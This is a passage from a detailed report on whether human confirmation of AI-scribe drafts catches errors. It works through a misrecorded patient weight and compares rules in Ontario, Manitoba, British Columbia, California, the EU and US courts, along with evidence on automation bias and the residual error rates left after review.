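The clinic can also limit the stated meaning of a confirmation to what the clinician could check. It can add a "cannot verify" button, next to "confirm", that keeps the prescription blocked and sends someone to weigh the man. And it can keep similar records of who chose the scribe, approved version 4.2 and designed the confirmation screen. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* sets a related condition for meaningful human control, that a responsible person or institution understands what the system can do and what effects it has. Dr Marsh can't meet that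 condition for the scribe, but the clinic's management can. Part 11 similarly requires organisations to hold people accountable for what they sign, but also to validate their systems and make sure that users are trained for their tasks.

Some of the responsibility for the dosing file is Dr Marsh's, because she had the patient in the room and could have asked him to step on a scale. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure an AI agent, which goes too far in this case. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault, discusses a legal approach that would leave room for the clinician's share. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, the company using it would carry the system's whole share of the fault and could not use the system's "autonomy" as an excuse. The clinician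 would answer only for her own share. Dividing the fault this way requires a record of what the machine did and what the clinician did, and the first design erases half of that record.

None of these measures can stop a hospital from blaming whoever signed and investigating no further. Clinicians who expect this may write their records to protect themselves. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners. Most of those who had seen record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying entries.

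### "A second model would check better than a person"

A second model might catch a weight error that a clinician would miss. Fatigue doesn't affect it after the fortieth prescription, and it can compare a recorded weight of 72 kg with every earlier weight in the patient's record. If last month's entry was 52 kg, the model could detect the jump immediately, while a busy clinician may never open that page.

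The second model needs independent evidence to check the first, such as old records or a reading from a scale. Eigner and colleagues warn that agreement between AI systems is not evidence that either has understood the claim correctly, since both can misread it in the same way. If both models in the clinic read "seventy-two" in the same transcript, they will agree on 72 even if the transcript is wrong.

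Some questions also can't be answered from the data. Eigner and colleagues gave their three tools the claim that the largest value of *x*e<sup>−*x*</sup>, for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The exact maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant as an exact number and true if it is rounded. Two of the tools proved both results, and the third was inconclusive. Only the person making the claim can say which was meant. In the clinic, the man may have to explain whether "seventy-two kilos" is his weight now or was his weight before his illness.

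These are reasons to choose the second model's inputs carefully, but the clinic should still use the model if tests show that it stops more wrong weights than clinicians do. That comparison is about reliability, meaning how often wrong values get through, and people are not necessarily more reliable than a model.

Brandes uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to others who can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. A model can produce an explanation on request, but *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* argues that an AI agent's account of itself is made up after the event, and that regulators should rely on records captured at the time. The model also does not lose a licence or pay damages. A person or an organisation has to answer for the decision to rely on it, however accurate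 it is.

That person can be someone other than the clinician at the screen. Brandes allows a stated rule to settle a matter, as long as the record identifies the rule and the authority behind it. A hospital could let a well-tested model approve routine weights and have its medical director sign for the policy and the tests that justified it. The record for each weight would then read "accepted under rule 12, approved by the medical director". It should not name a clinician who never looked at the value.

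## What do laws and regulators require?

How much of this the law requires depends on the field. Four questions make the rules easier to compare: must someone mark AI-written content as such, must a person confirm it, must the confirmation leave a record, and must any action wait until a person has confirmed the content? In medicine, police reports, EU law and American courts, human confirmation is the most clearly required of the four, though not always. The rules usually don't require the action to wait for it.

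### Medicine and the "drafting fiction"

*Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) analysed 74 official English-language documents from health departments, regulators and health-system bodies. Thirteen dealt directly with AI scribes or AI-written clinical notes. The other 61 covered related subjects that also affect scribes, such as medical devices, privacy and government use of AI.

Atiku found that official documents treat an AI-written note as a draft until a clinician reviews and accepts it, and as the clinician's own record from then on. Atiku calls this convention the "drafting fiction", using "fiction" in the legal sense of something people agree to treat as true because it is useful, not to accuse anyone of deception. Hospitals use the convention to reassure patients. The Royal Devon hospital trust in England, for example, promises in a leaflet that clinicians will "always review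 the notes". Medical regulators use it to settle who is responsible, and New Zealand's Medical Council adds that a doctor's registration cannot pass to an AI system.

In the dosing file, the weight of 72 kg was a draft at 10:42 and became part of the record at 10:51, when Dr Marsh pressed the button. The value stayed the same, but the person answerable for it changed.

The 13 direct documents all say that clinicians must check, but they don't specify what checking involves. A clinician could compare the note with her memory, the transcript, the recording, other fields in the record or the patient's answer. Dr Marsh read one line of transcript, and most of this guidance gives no way to tell whether that was enough. Few of the documents state how long a careful review should take or how a clinic should protect time for it.

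The review that these same documents call for is demanding. Australia's safety commission warns of invented diagnoses, missing treatment steps and confusion between "medication" and "mediation". A Welsh health board warns that a scribe may turn "does" into "does not". A testing centre in south-west England found errors in the summaries from every product it tried, and found that accuracy changed as suppliers updated their software. A clinician who has learned a scribe's usual errors could therefore miss new ones after an update.

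Atiku wants future guidance to define a reasonable standard of checking, including what to compare the note with and when. Clinics would also have to set aside time for the review and keep some evidence of it. Atiku's documents cannot show whether clinicians would find more errors under such a standard.

The study depends heavily on one person's judgement, because Atiku coded all the documents alone. Atiku first assigned 714 labels for topics that the documents covered, then removed 344 of them after rereading the sources. That is a high rate of correction, although others can check each of the remaining 370 labels against a published extract. The sample also left out professional associations such as the British Medical Association, because they have no regulatory authority over their members. These associations may offer more practical advice on how to review a note.

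### Ontario's block and Manitoba's label

Ontario comes closest to requiring a readiness check. Its Information and Privacy Commissioner released guidance on AI scribes on 28 January 2026 (Di Felice, 2026, *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians*). Atiku reports that clinicians must review AI-generated health information for accuracy before it enters the electronic record. The commissioner also anticipated scribes that write to the record before anyone has checked the content. Their software must be able to flag content that has "not yet been reviewed" and prevent its disclosure until someone has verified it.

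The flag shows only that a review is missing, so it cannot replace an origin tag once Dr Marsh has accepted the 72.

The block is also narrower than a readiness check, because disclosure normally means giving information to someone outside the organisation. It would stop an unreviewed history summary from going to an outside specialist, but it might not stop the clinic's own software from calculating a dose from an unreviewed weight. BLG's *What health organizations need to know about the new AI scribe guidelines* (2026), a law firm's comparison of three provinces, describes Ontario as requiring human review before anyone relies on the content. The clinician therefore has a duty to review the weight before relying on it for a dose, but the software requirement may not enforce that duty.

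It is not always clear how binding the guidance is. *Artificial Intelligence* (Minutti, 2026), a presentation by an adviser in the commissioner's office, describes the guidance and its checklist as containing both "concrete requirements and best practices". The underlying duties come from Ontario's health privacy law. In Nova Scotia, the Department of Health and Wellness expects each professional regulator to write its own policy on scribes, so a doctor and a nurse in the same clinic could work under different rules.

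Manitoba's guidelines deal with origin more directly. In them, Shared Health, a provincial health organisation, tells clinicians to label AI-generated notes with words such as "Generated by" and the name of the scribe, as Atiku reports. Naming the scribe is useful because several products are in use. According to Shared Health's *AI Scribe Resources*, Manitoba received 550 licences under a national programme, and clinicians with independently owned record systems could choose any of the pre-qualified scribes.

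Manitoba's label covers a whole note, so it would not show which sentence of the history summary the clinician had rewritten. It also lacks a version number, at least in the wording that Atiku quotes. HL7's labels can mark a single element, but a person reading the note can see Manitoba's label without special software.

### What the duty to review adds to the law

British Columbia's privacy regulator, OIPC BC, has derived a duty to review AI output from a law that does not mention AI. The province's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA) requires organisations to make a reasonable effort to keep personal information accurate and complete if they are likely to use it in a decision about someone or disclose it to another organisation. This covers information such as a patient's weight. The regulator's guidance, *PIPA and AI scribes*, applies this requirement to AI scribes. The responsible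 medical professional must review and edit any transcript, summary or report before it enters the patient's record or anyone uses or discloses it.

This wording goes further than Ontario's disclosure block because it covers the dose calculation as well as the referral letter. But it relies on clinics to write a policy and on clinicians to follow it, and the guidance doesn't require software to stop the calculation. The guidance applies mainly to private practices and clinics, not to most hospitals.

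The regulator recognises that a review policy may stop working, because clinicians who find a scribe accurate most of the time may review its notes less carefully. Its guidance therefore calls for regular audits of both the scribe's accuracy and the staff's adherence to the policy. The guidance is unusual in asking for audits of adherence, which a clinic with confirmation records could do fairly easily.

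Rules on recording the review are much less detailed. The University of Calgary suggests a paragraph for the patient's chart that describes the consent discussion and ends with a statement that the clinician "reviewed and edited the final note for accuracy and completeness". Because patients consent before the consultation and clinicians review the note afterwards, a clinician who pastes the whole paragraph at the time of consent records a review that has not happened. Even if it is pasted after the review, identical wording on every note does not show what the clinician checked. The FDA's Part 11 rule at least requires a separate act of signing, with a name, a time and a stated meaning.

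Clinicians have reason to take the duty seriously even where its details are vague. The CMPA, which defends Canadian doctors in legal cases, advises them to review scribe notes and raises the case of a patient injured by an error in an entry nobody had reviewed. A court in such a case might have to decide what a reasonable review would have been, which most of the guidance leaves open.

### Privacy rules that delete the evidence

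Some of the same guidance makes the review harder to reconstruct. Ontario's best practice, according to BLG, is to delete recordings and transcripts once the clinic has stored a human-validated summary. Alberta expects deletion after transcription and validation by the clinician. In British Columbia, clinics must not keep voice recordings after transcription without a clear and reasonable purpose.

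The dosing file lists "Recording, 6 min 14 s" as the source of the weight. Under Ontario's practice, Dr Marsh could play the recording before confirming the weight, but an investigator could not play it a month later. In British Columbia, the recording might be gone before she starts checking. She would then have only the transcript, and if the speech recogniser misheard the man, the transcript would contain the same error.

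Privacy is a good reason to delete recordings. A voice can identify a person and reveal things about them, and Atiku reports that Ontario's commissioner considers it potentially "virtually impossible to de-identify". Recordings also pick up family members and details unrelated to the patient's care.

A sensible compromise is to keep the recording until the clinician has finished her review, because checking the note is a clear and reasonable purpose. The clinic could then delete the recording and keep the short transcript excerpt shown on screen. PIPA partly supports keeping that excerpt, because organisations must retain personal information for at least a year if they used it to make a decision that directly affected someone. An investigator could still see what Dr Marsh saw, but could no longer find out whether the man said "fifty-two" or mentioned an old weight, so the clinic should investigate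 any suspected scribe error before it deletes the recording.

### Police reports

California's law on AI-written police reports, SB 524, has applied since January 2026. It requires police agencies to have a policy under which any report written wholly or partly with AI names the program and discloses that AI was used. The officer who prepared the report must sign it to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

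The agency must also keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report. An audit trail must identify the person who used the AI and any video or audio that went into the draft. Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, which makes something very close to Atiku's drafting fiction an explicit legal rule.

The requirement to keep drafts responds to a dispute about Draft One, a product from the police-equipment company Axon. Draft One writes a police report from the audio of an officer's body camera. The officer has to fill in or remove bracketed gaps, review the text and sign off on it. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the software did not save the original AI draft. If an officer later blamed the AI for a false sentence, nobody could compare the draft with the final report to see whether the officer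 or the AI had written it.

An Axon product manager had said that the company left out this storage to avoid creating extra disclosure problems for police and prosecutors. Axon also emphasises that an officer must review and approve each report. That requirement establishes who is responsible for the report, but it does not show a defence lawyer whether a detail came from the officer's memory or from the software.

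SB 524's notice covers the whole report and is no more specific than Manitoba's label, but anyone with both the AI draft and the final report can compare them and find every sentence the officer changed. They cannot tell whether the officer considered the unchanged sentences. However, an officer who submits long AI drafts unchanged week after week would be easy to identify, and a supervisor could ask why.

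The law requires the signature but does not specify a technical check to block unsigned reports. An agency could add one with little extra work, since it already has to collect the signature.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a readiness check in its rules on remote biometric identification, such as using facial recognition to find a person in a crowd. Under Article 14, the organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Article 12 requires the system's logs to identify those people.

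The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match in these settings can deprive someone of their liberty, so this exception could remove the safeguard where people need it most.

The general rules for high-risk AI systems are looser. This category includes many systems used in hiring, credit and policing, and some medical devices. Article 12 requires that these systems can record events automatically. Article 14 requires that they be designed so people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. A hospital could meet these requirements without having a clinician confirm every value, because Article 14 requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each output.

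These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved their start date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

Under Article 50(4), an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The organisation is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for the publication.

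Confirmation therefore removes the need for a visible label, much as if the dosing software changed "generated" to "human" when Dr Marsh pressed the button. Dropping the label is easier to defend for a news article than for a patient's weight. A reader mainly needs to know that a publisher stands behind the article and will correct it, but a pharmacist needs to know that a scribe supplied the 72, because that suggests what to check.

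The article also does not define how thorough the review must be or require a record of it. A publisher that relies on the exemption would be wise to keep a record of the editor's name, the date and the version they approved, because it may otherwise be hard to show that anyone reviewed the text before publication.

### Signatures in American courts

American lawyers had to vouch for the content of their filings long before generative AI. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every written filing. By presenting the filing to the court, the signer certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing the law, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or are likely to after further investigation. The signer must make "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances" before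 certifying this.

Rule 11 does not require lawyers to disclose that AI helped with a filing, although some judges do in their own courts. The rule applies in the same way whether a language model, a junior colleague or the lawyer invented a case cited in the filing.

In early 2025, the plaintiffs' lawyers in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a Wyoming case, filed a document that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One lawyer had used his firm's AI tool to add them. Two others had their signatures on the document but had not read it. The judge fined the first lawyer $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each.

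The signatures allowed the judge to punish lawyers who had not written any of the filing, but the invented cases still reached the court.

The court must strike an unsigned filing unless the lawyer promptly corrects the omission. This rule resembles a readiness check, but it tests only whether the signature exists. *Guarded Commits* goes further by requiring the approval to match the exact item and the evidence the reviewer was shown.

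Health regulators could still learn from Rule 11. The word "reasonable" is vague, but judges explain in published decisions what a lawyer should have done, and the minimum for a citation is clearly to find the case and read it. Regulators could set similar minimum checks for the fields that most affect treatment. If a weight determines a dose, the clinician might have to compare it with a recent measurement or have someone weigh the patient. A short list of such checks would help Dr Marsh more than another general instruction to review the note.

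### The answers compared

None of these rules requires the full design. Ontario's block, Manitoba's label and California's retained draft would together cover much of it, but no authority combines all three.

| Rules | Must someone mark the origin? | Must a person confirm? | Must the act leave a record? | Must the action wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario guidance on scribes | Software must flag unreviewed content | Yes | The flag tracks whether review has happened | Yes, for disclosure |
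| Manitoba guidelines on scribes | Yes, on the whole note | Yes, under the medical regulator's advice | No detailed standard | Before entry into the record, but as a duty on the doctor |
| California, SB 524 | Yes, on the report | Yes, the officer | Yes: signature, first draft and audit trail | The report needs a signature, but the law specifies no technical block |
| EU, high-risk systems in general (not yet in force) | Not for each value | People must be able to oversee and intervene | Automatic logs of events | No general block |
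| EU, remote biometric identification (not yet in force) | Not for each value | Yes, two people, with exceptions | Yes, including who verified the match | Yes, with the same exceptions |
| EU, published text on matters of public interest | Yes, unless the review exemption applies | Only to use the exemption | The article prescribes no record | No, the publisher can label the text instead |
| US federal civil courts, Rule 11 | No | Yes, the person who signs | A signature | The court strikes unsigned filings unless someone promptly corrects them |

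## Do people find the errors when they are asked to confirm?

People who are asked to confirm AI-generated content find some of the errors. In one experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists gave the right answer less than half the time, and inexperienced ones about a fifth of the time. How much this matters for a dosing file also depends on how many errors the drafts contain.

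### How often the drafts are wrong

When Ontario was choosing suppliers of AI scribes for its doctors, its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. Medical professionals then judged whether the scribes' notes were accurate and complete. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario (2026) later reviewed the evaluators' comments and found at least one inaccuracy in the notes from each of the 20 approved vendors.

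| Problem in the notes | Vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Invented content, such as a blood test nobody had mentioned | 9 |
| A different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 |
| Key mental health details missing in at least one of the two tests | 17 |
| Mental health details missing in both tests | 6 |

Some of the invented content would be hard to notice because clinicians expect to see sentences like it in a note. One example was "no masses found", although nobody in the recording had discussed masses.

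The table counts vendors, so it doesn't give an error rate per note or field, and two recordings would be too few to estimate one. Vendors also produced the notes on their own premises and had to attest that the notes were unedited. The auditor points out that vendors could still have processed the recordings several times, which would make the scribes look better than they are in a clinic.

The tests may, however, be out of date. Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, dates them to 2024 and argues that models have improved since (Glauser, 2026, *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, links the findings to tools in use through summer 2025. Li's date seems more likely, because the tests were part of choosing vendors for a purchasing arrangement that began in April 2025.

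Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, compared with 30% for the company's presence in Ontario. There was no minimum accuracy score, so a vendor could have scored zero and still won approval. That left doctors to catch the errors, but the software did not have to make them confirm that they had checked a note. The auditor recommended requiring this, and Supply Ontario agreed, but it committed only to exploring with vendors whether mandatory confirmation was feasible in future purchases.

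The minister responsible for procurement, Stephen Crawford, replied that doctors make the final decisions on prescribing, according to CP24 (2026). Physicians who spoke to Glauser similarly objected that the audit had ignored their review of the notes. They have a point, because the audit examined drafts and cannot show how many errors reached a patient's record. But review removes errors only if doctors find them, and the audit did not test whether they do.

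Doctors can report only the errors they noticed, so their own experience can't show whether they catch them all. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, told Glauser that his scribe had once changed a patient's country of origin from Iran to Iraq, and another time had recorded that a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week did not drink. He corrected both errors immediately. Finding any he missed would require someone else to compare his signed notes with the recordings.

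Fox and colleagues found failures in 31.3% of scribe notes, which gives a better idea of how often errors occur. If each note had 20 fields and errors occurred independently, about 1.9% of fields would contain an error. Real notes don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the figure helps in judging the invented rates used later in this section.

### What happens when experts see a wrong suggestion

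Researchers need to know which values are wrong to measure how many errors reviewers find, and the simplest way is to plant the errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes such an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard classification of breast images. They also saw a suggested category, which they believed came from a new AI product.

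The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Right answers when the suggestion was right | Right answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were right. The more experienced groups did better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group then gave the wrong category more often than the right one.

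Correct suggestions probably helped some readers, which would raise the first column, so the drop between the columns is probably not all harm from the wrong suggestions. The review also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated.

Dr Marsh's task should be easier than reading a mammogram because she can check a weight with a scale. But 72 kg is a plausible weight, so she has little reason to check it.

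*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in which clinicians did better. They accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. Presumably the clinicians rejected the other three quarters. The article also cites a study of electronic prescribing in which erroneous alerts increased prescribing errors overall.

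These results vary too much to support a single detection rate. They suggest that a reviewer might find between a fifth and three quarters of the errors, depending on the task and the person. A clinic would need to measure the rate for its own scribe, and probably separately for different kinds of field, since a wrong drug name may be easier to spot than a wrong weight.

### Why reviewers miss errors

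One reason people miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system did not prompt them. High workload, complex tasks, time pressure and trust in the system all make the bias more likely. According to the article, some measures can reduce it, but none reliably removes it.

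Dr Marsh commits an error of commission if she accepts the 72. She commits an error of omission if the man mentions an allergy, the scribe leaves it out, and she prescribes without thinking of it.

The readiness check is especially weak against omissions, because a missing allergy leaves nothing to confirm. Dr Marsh could read every sentence of the history summary, correctly confirm each one and still release a drug the man can't take. The check would catch this only if the file had a required field for allergies, and even then the file would pass if the scribe filled that field with "none known". In the Ontario tests, more vendors had missing mental health details than had wrong drugs or invented content.

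Fluent writing may make automation bias worse, since a confident sentence can seem better supported than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this as plausible but reports finding no study that tested it directly.

Habituation is a different problem. People respond less to a signal the more often they see it, and *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, another review, describes how clinicians who receive too many false alarms may ignore important alerts. Pressing "confirm" can soon become automatic too, because if the weights the scribe records are right 97 times out of 100, it is the right response 97 times. Even a clinician who distrusts the scribe may end up confirming its notes without reading them properly.

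The same review describes a feedback loop in which clinicians accept wrong recommendations and the algorithm then learns from them. If the clinic used confirmed values to train its next scribe, the false 72 would count as a correct example.

People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Someone who has found nothing in a long series of images may stop looking sooner, or want stronger evidence before reporting a problem. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. If a scribe gets one field in 200 wrong, a reviewer may go days without seeing an error. An experiment with many planted errors could therefore make reviewers look more alert than they would be at work.

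All three effects can become stronger as AI models improve. When a scribe is more accurate, people trust it more, press the confirmation button more routinely and have fewer errors to find. The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise, because a better model will probably stop making obvious errors, such as "720 kg", before it stops making plausible ones, such as a false "72 kg".

### The work left after drafting

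Finding errors takes time and information, and a clinic may not give its reviewers enough of either. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, studied this problem using the discharge of newborns from hospital as a test case. They use "oversight asymmetry" to describe cases where a particular person must verify an AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so effectively.

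The concept depends on the task as well as the person. Dr Marsh can weigh the man, but a pharmacist who had to confirm the same weight that evening, after the man had gone home and the recording had been deleted, would be responsible for the figure with no way to check it.

The evidence comes from 64 public Reddit threads, not from observation of hospitals. The threads contained 2,848 comments from 1,723 accounts, and 49 of the threads contributed to the findings. The researchers first looked for discussions of AI-assisted discharge notes for newborns but found almost none, so they analysed discussions of discharge and of AI documentation separately and then compared them. The finding about checking work after AI drafting rests on four threads, none of which documents the use of AI in discharging a newborn.

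In one of those threads, a rehabilitation clinician had received an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. The summary was well written and listed the patient's drugs, but it did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers or the dose of an anticonvulsant. The clinician could not tell whether the patient had had a seizure or whether anyone planned to reduce the dose. The summary was inadequate even if every fact it listed was true. To check it properly, someone would have to reconstruct the reasoning from the original notes or ask the doctors who had treated the patient.

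A physician in another thread had stopped using scribes because every note still needed review and editing. The physician had also organised and checked their own thinking while writing notes, so using a scribe had removed a safeguard.

Other contributors had better experiences. One always read the AI's summary, checked the details of consultations and added what was missing. This contributor estimated that the tool at least halved the time spent. Several contributors valued having each statement linked to its source note.

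Some contributors expected managers to fill any saved time with more patients. Atiku and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, since their AI-related evidence for it consists of predictions and complaints. If it happened, it would be a serious problem, because clinicians would lose time they could use for checking. Glauser cites a US study of five academic medical centres in which scribes were associated with 16 minutes less documentation for every eight hours of patient care. This figure alone doesn't show whether clinicians saved those minutes by typing less or by reading less carefully.

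*AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*, from the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, describes a 2026 Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care clinics. The analysis suggests that AI drafts do not consistently reduce clinicians' documentation work and sometimes add editing. More editing could mean that clinicians are reviewing the drafts seriously, but it is a poor measure of how many errors they find, because they might fix the tone and miss a wrong dose.

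### When a human pass lowered accuracy

Adding a person's work to an AI system's output can also reduce its accuracy, as it did in a small test in *Metadata Reconstruction from Values Alone* (Helwig, 2026). The system, Rosetta, works out what the columns of a poorly documented database mean so that a language model can answer questions about the data. Helwig used 25 questions about a synthetic data warehouse to compare descriptions from an automated process with descriptions from one unpaid human expert. A response counted as correct if the system made the right choice between answering the question, asking for confirmation and refusing.

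| Source of the column descriptions | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Human expert alone | 76% (19 of 25) |
| Automated process alone | 88% (22 of 25) |
| Automated process, then the human expert | 80% (20 of 25) |

The human pass lowered the score by two questions. The expert described 47 of the 171 columns in an estimated one to two hours, while the automated process described all 171 in 16 minutes. Helwig attributes the drop to the expert's descriptions, which were shorter and less specific than the automated ones.

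This is weak evidence against human confirmation. The results differed by only two questions out of 25, and a paid expert with more time might have written better descriptions. The test also measured the effect of adding human text, not of asking someone to find errors in a draft. In another of Helwig's synthetic warehouses, curation after the automated process raised accuracy from 90% to 95%, a difference of one question out of 20.

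The result is still a reminder that reviewers can introduce errors. Dr Marsh might change a correct weight of 52 kg to 62 kg because she misremembers an earlier visit. A study that counts only the errors reviewers remove would overstate the benefit of review.

In one condition of Helwig's larger test, on a public benchmark, the system's own descriptions were marked as expert-approved facts through the same software path that a human reviewer uses. The approvals made the system answer more of the questions (59%, compared with 51% without them), although nobody had supplied new information. Its answers were no less accurate in this test (86% correct, compared with 82%). But if software treats confirmed values as more reliable, careless confirmations will affect every later step that uses those values.

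### Confirmation at high volume

In a lawsuit against the US health insurer Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that its physician reviewers used an algorithm called PxDx to deny thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review" (*Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)*, 2025). They also contend that the doctors did not look at policyholders' files, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025).

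At the end of March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd partly granted Cigna's request to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the claims for denial of benefits because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but let them amend those claims. He let at least some plaintiffs continue with claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty (the duty to act in the interests of plan members). Courthouse News connects that decision to Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. A company that promises human review can therefore face a legal claim if the review is only nominal.

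The case was still at an early stage in August 2026. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) filed on 12 August removed one plaintiff, leaving two named plaintiffs. In another *Joint Stipulation* (2026) later that month, the parties asked the court for more time. The existing deadline for questioning witnesses was 30 September, and the parties had not yet argued whether the case could proceed as a class action. In ruling on the motion to dismiss, the court considered whether the complaint was legally sufficient, not whether the allegations were true.

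If the plaintiffs are right, the human step could not catch errors because nobody examined the evidence. Having too many files to review can be enough to cause this, even when reviewers mean well. A reviewer with eight hours to confirm 500 files, each with 20 generated fields, has less than a minute per file and under three seconds per field, even without breaks. Before a hospital introduces a confirmation rule, it can work out whether its staff could follow it.

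### What better models do to the value of review

A simple calculation shows how error rates and detection rates combine. Let *n* be the number of generated fields in a file, *e* the chance that each is wrong and *d* the share of errors a reviewer finds and corrects. Then:

errors left per file = *n* × *e* × (1 − *d*)

chance of at least one error left = 1 − (1 − *e* × (1 − *d*))<sup>*n*</sup>

The second formula assumes that errors and detections are independent from field to field. All the numbers below are illustrative.

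A draft with 20 fields and an error rate of 3% per field contains 0.6 errors on average. A reviewer who finds 60% of them leaves an average of 0.24. Each field then has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, so the chance that the draft still contains at least one error is 1 − 0.988<sup>20</sup>, or about 21%.

Now suppose the model improves, and the reviewer becomes less attentive because errors are rare:

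| Error rate | Detection rate | Errors in draft | Removed by review | Left after review | Chance of at least one left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 21% |
| 2% | 30% | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 25% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 7% |

Patients are much safer in the last row than in the first, even though the reviewer finds only half as large a share of the errors. Review now removes 0.03 errors per file, down from 0.36. The better model with no reviewer would leave 0.10 errors per file, still fewer than the older model left with a fairly careful reviewer. On these numbers, a clinic that had to choose between a better scribe and more checking should buy the better scribe.

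The middle row shows why a small improvement in the model can be dangerous. The model makes a third fewer errors, but the reviewer catches half as large a share of them, so more errors get through than before. If the reviewer catches 30% of errors, the model's error rate has to fall below about 1.7% before fewer errors remain in the file than at the start. A hospital that upgrades its scribe should therefore measure the errors left after review as well as those in the drafts.

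Mistaken corrections matter more as the drafts improve. In the first row, review does more good than harm if the reviewer spoils fewer than about one in 54 correct values. In the last row, spoiling about one in 660 cancels the benefit. Dr Marsh would have to type and remember numbers extremely reliably for her review of every field to help at all.

The calculation's least realistic assumption is that errors occur and are caught independently of one another. One misheard sentence can put the same wrong weight in two fields, and a tired clinician may miss both. If errors cluster like this, the average number left stays the same for given error and detection rates, but the chance that a file contains at least one error would be lower than in the table, and the affected files would contain more errors each.

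The formulas also give every error the same weight. If checking a field takes ten seconds, the reviewer in the first row spends about nine minutes for each error removed, and the one in the last row nearly two hours. Spending two hours is reasonable to prevent a dangerous overdose, but not to correct a misspelled street name. As models improve, confirming every generated field becomes harder to justify as a way to catch errors, but there can still be a strong case for confirming the few fields where a mistake could seriously harm someone. Accountability is a separate reason to record a confirmation.

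## Which designs help reviewers find errors, and what do they cost?

Automatic prescribing alerts are better supported by evidence than any design meant to help people review AI drafts better. Researchers have tested the alerts on real prescribing and counted what clinicians did. Studies of review tools more often measure whether people liked the tool, and the experiments that counted missed errors have had mixed results.

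### Links from each statement to its source

A source link lets a reviewer click on a statement and see the passage behind it. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) describes one for AI summaries of long medical records. When a clinician clicks on a summary sentence, the software opens the original note beside the summary, scrolls to the best-matching sentence and highlights it. It finds the match by scoring how similar the two sentences are in meaning, and classes the summary sentence as "verified" if the score is at least 0.70.

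Forty-six clinicians tried the tool on invented patient charts in sessions of about half an hour. They gave it an average usability score of 86.25 out of 100, and many said it was faster than searching through a cited document. The researchers did not measure how long checking took or whether anyone noticed an unsupported statement, and they say the study can't show whether the links help clinicians find errors.

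The similarity score could mislead a reviewer. "He has a history of kidney disease" and "he has no history of kidney disease" are very similar sentences with opposite meanings, so a false summary might still count as verified. The clinicians liked being able to check only the statements that seemed important or unexpected. That is a sensible use of their time, but they could miss an error that looks plausible, such as an incorrect weight of 72 kg.

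*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) presents SCILIRE, which extracts tables of data from scientific papers. For each cell, SCILIRE shows how closely the value matches the paper's text and the three paragraphs most likely to support it. Text matching works better for a long chemical name than for a short number, because the same number can appear with different meanings. In the transcript of a consultation, for example, "72" could be a pulse or a house number.

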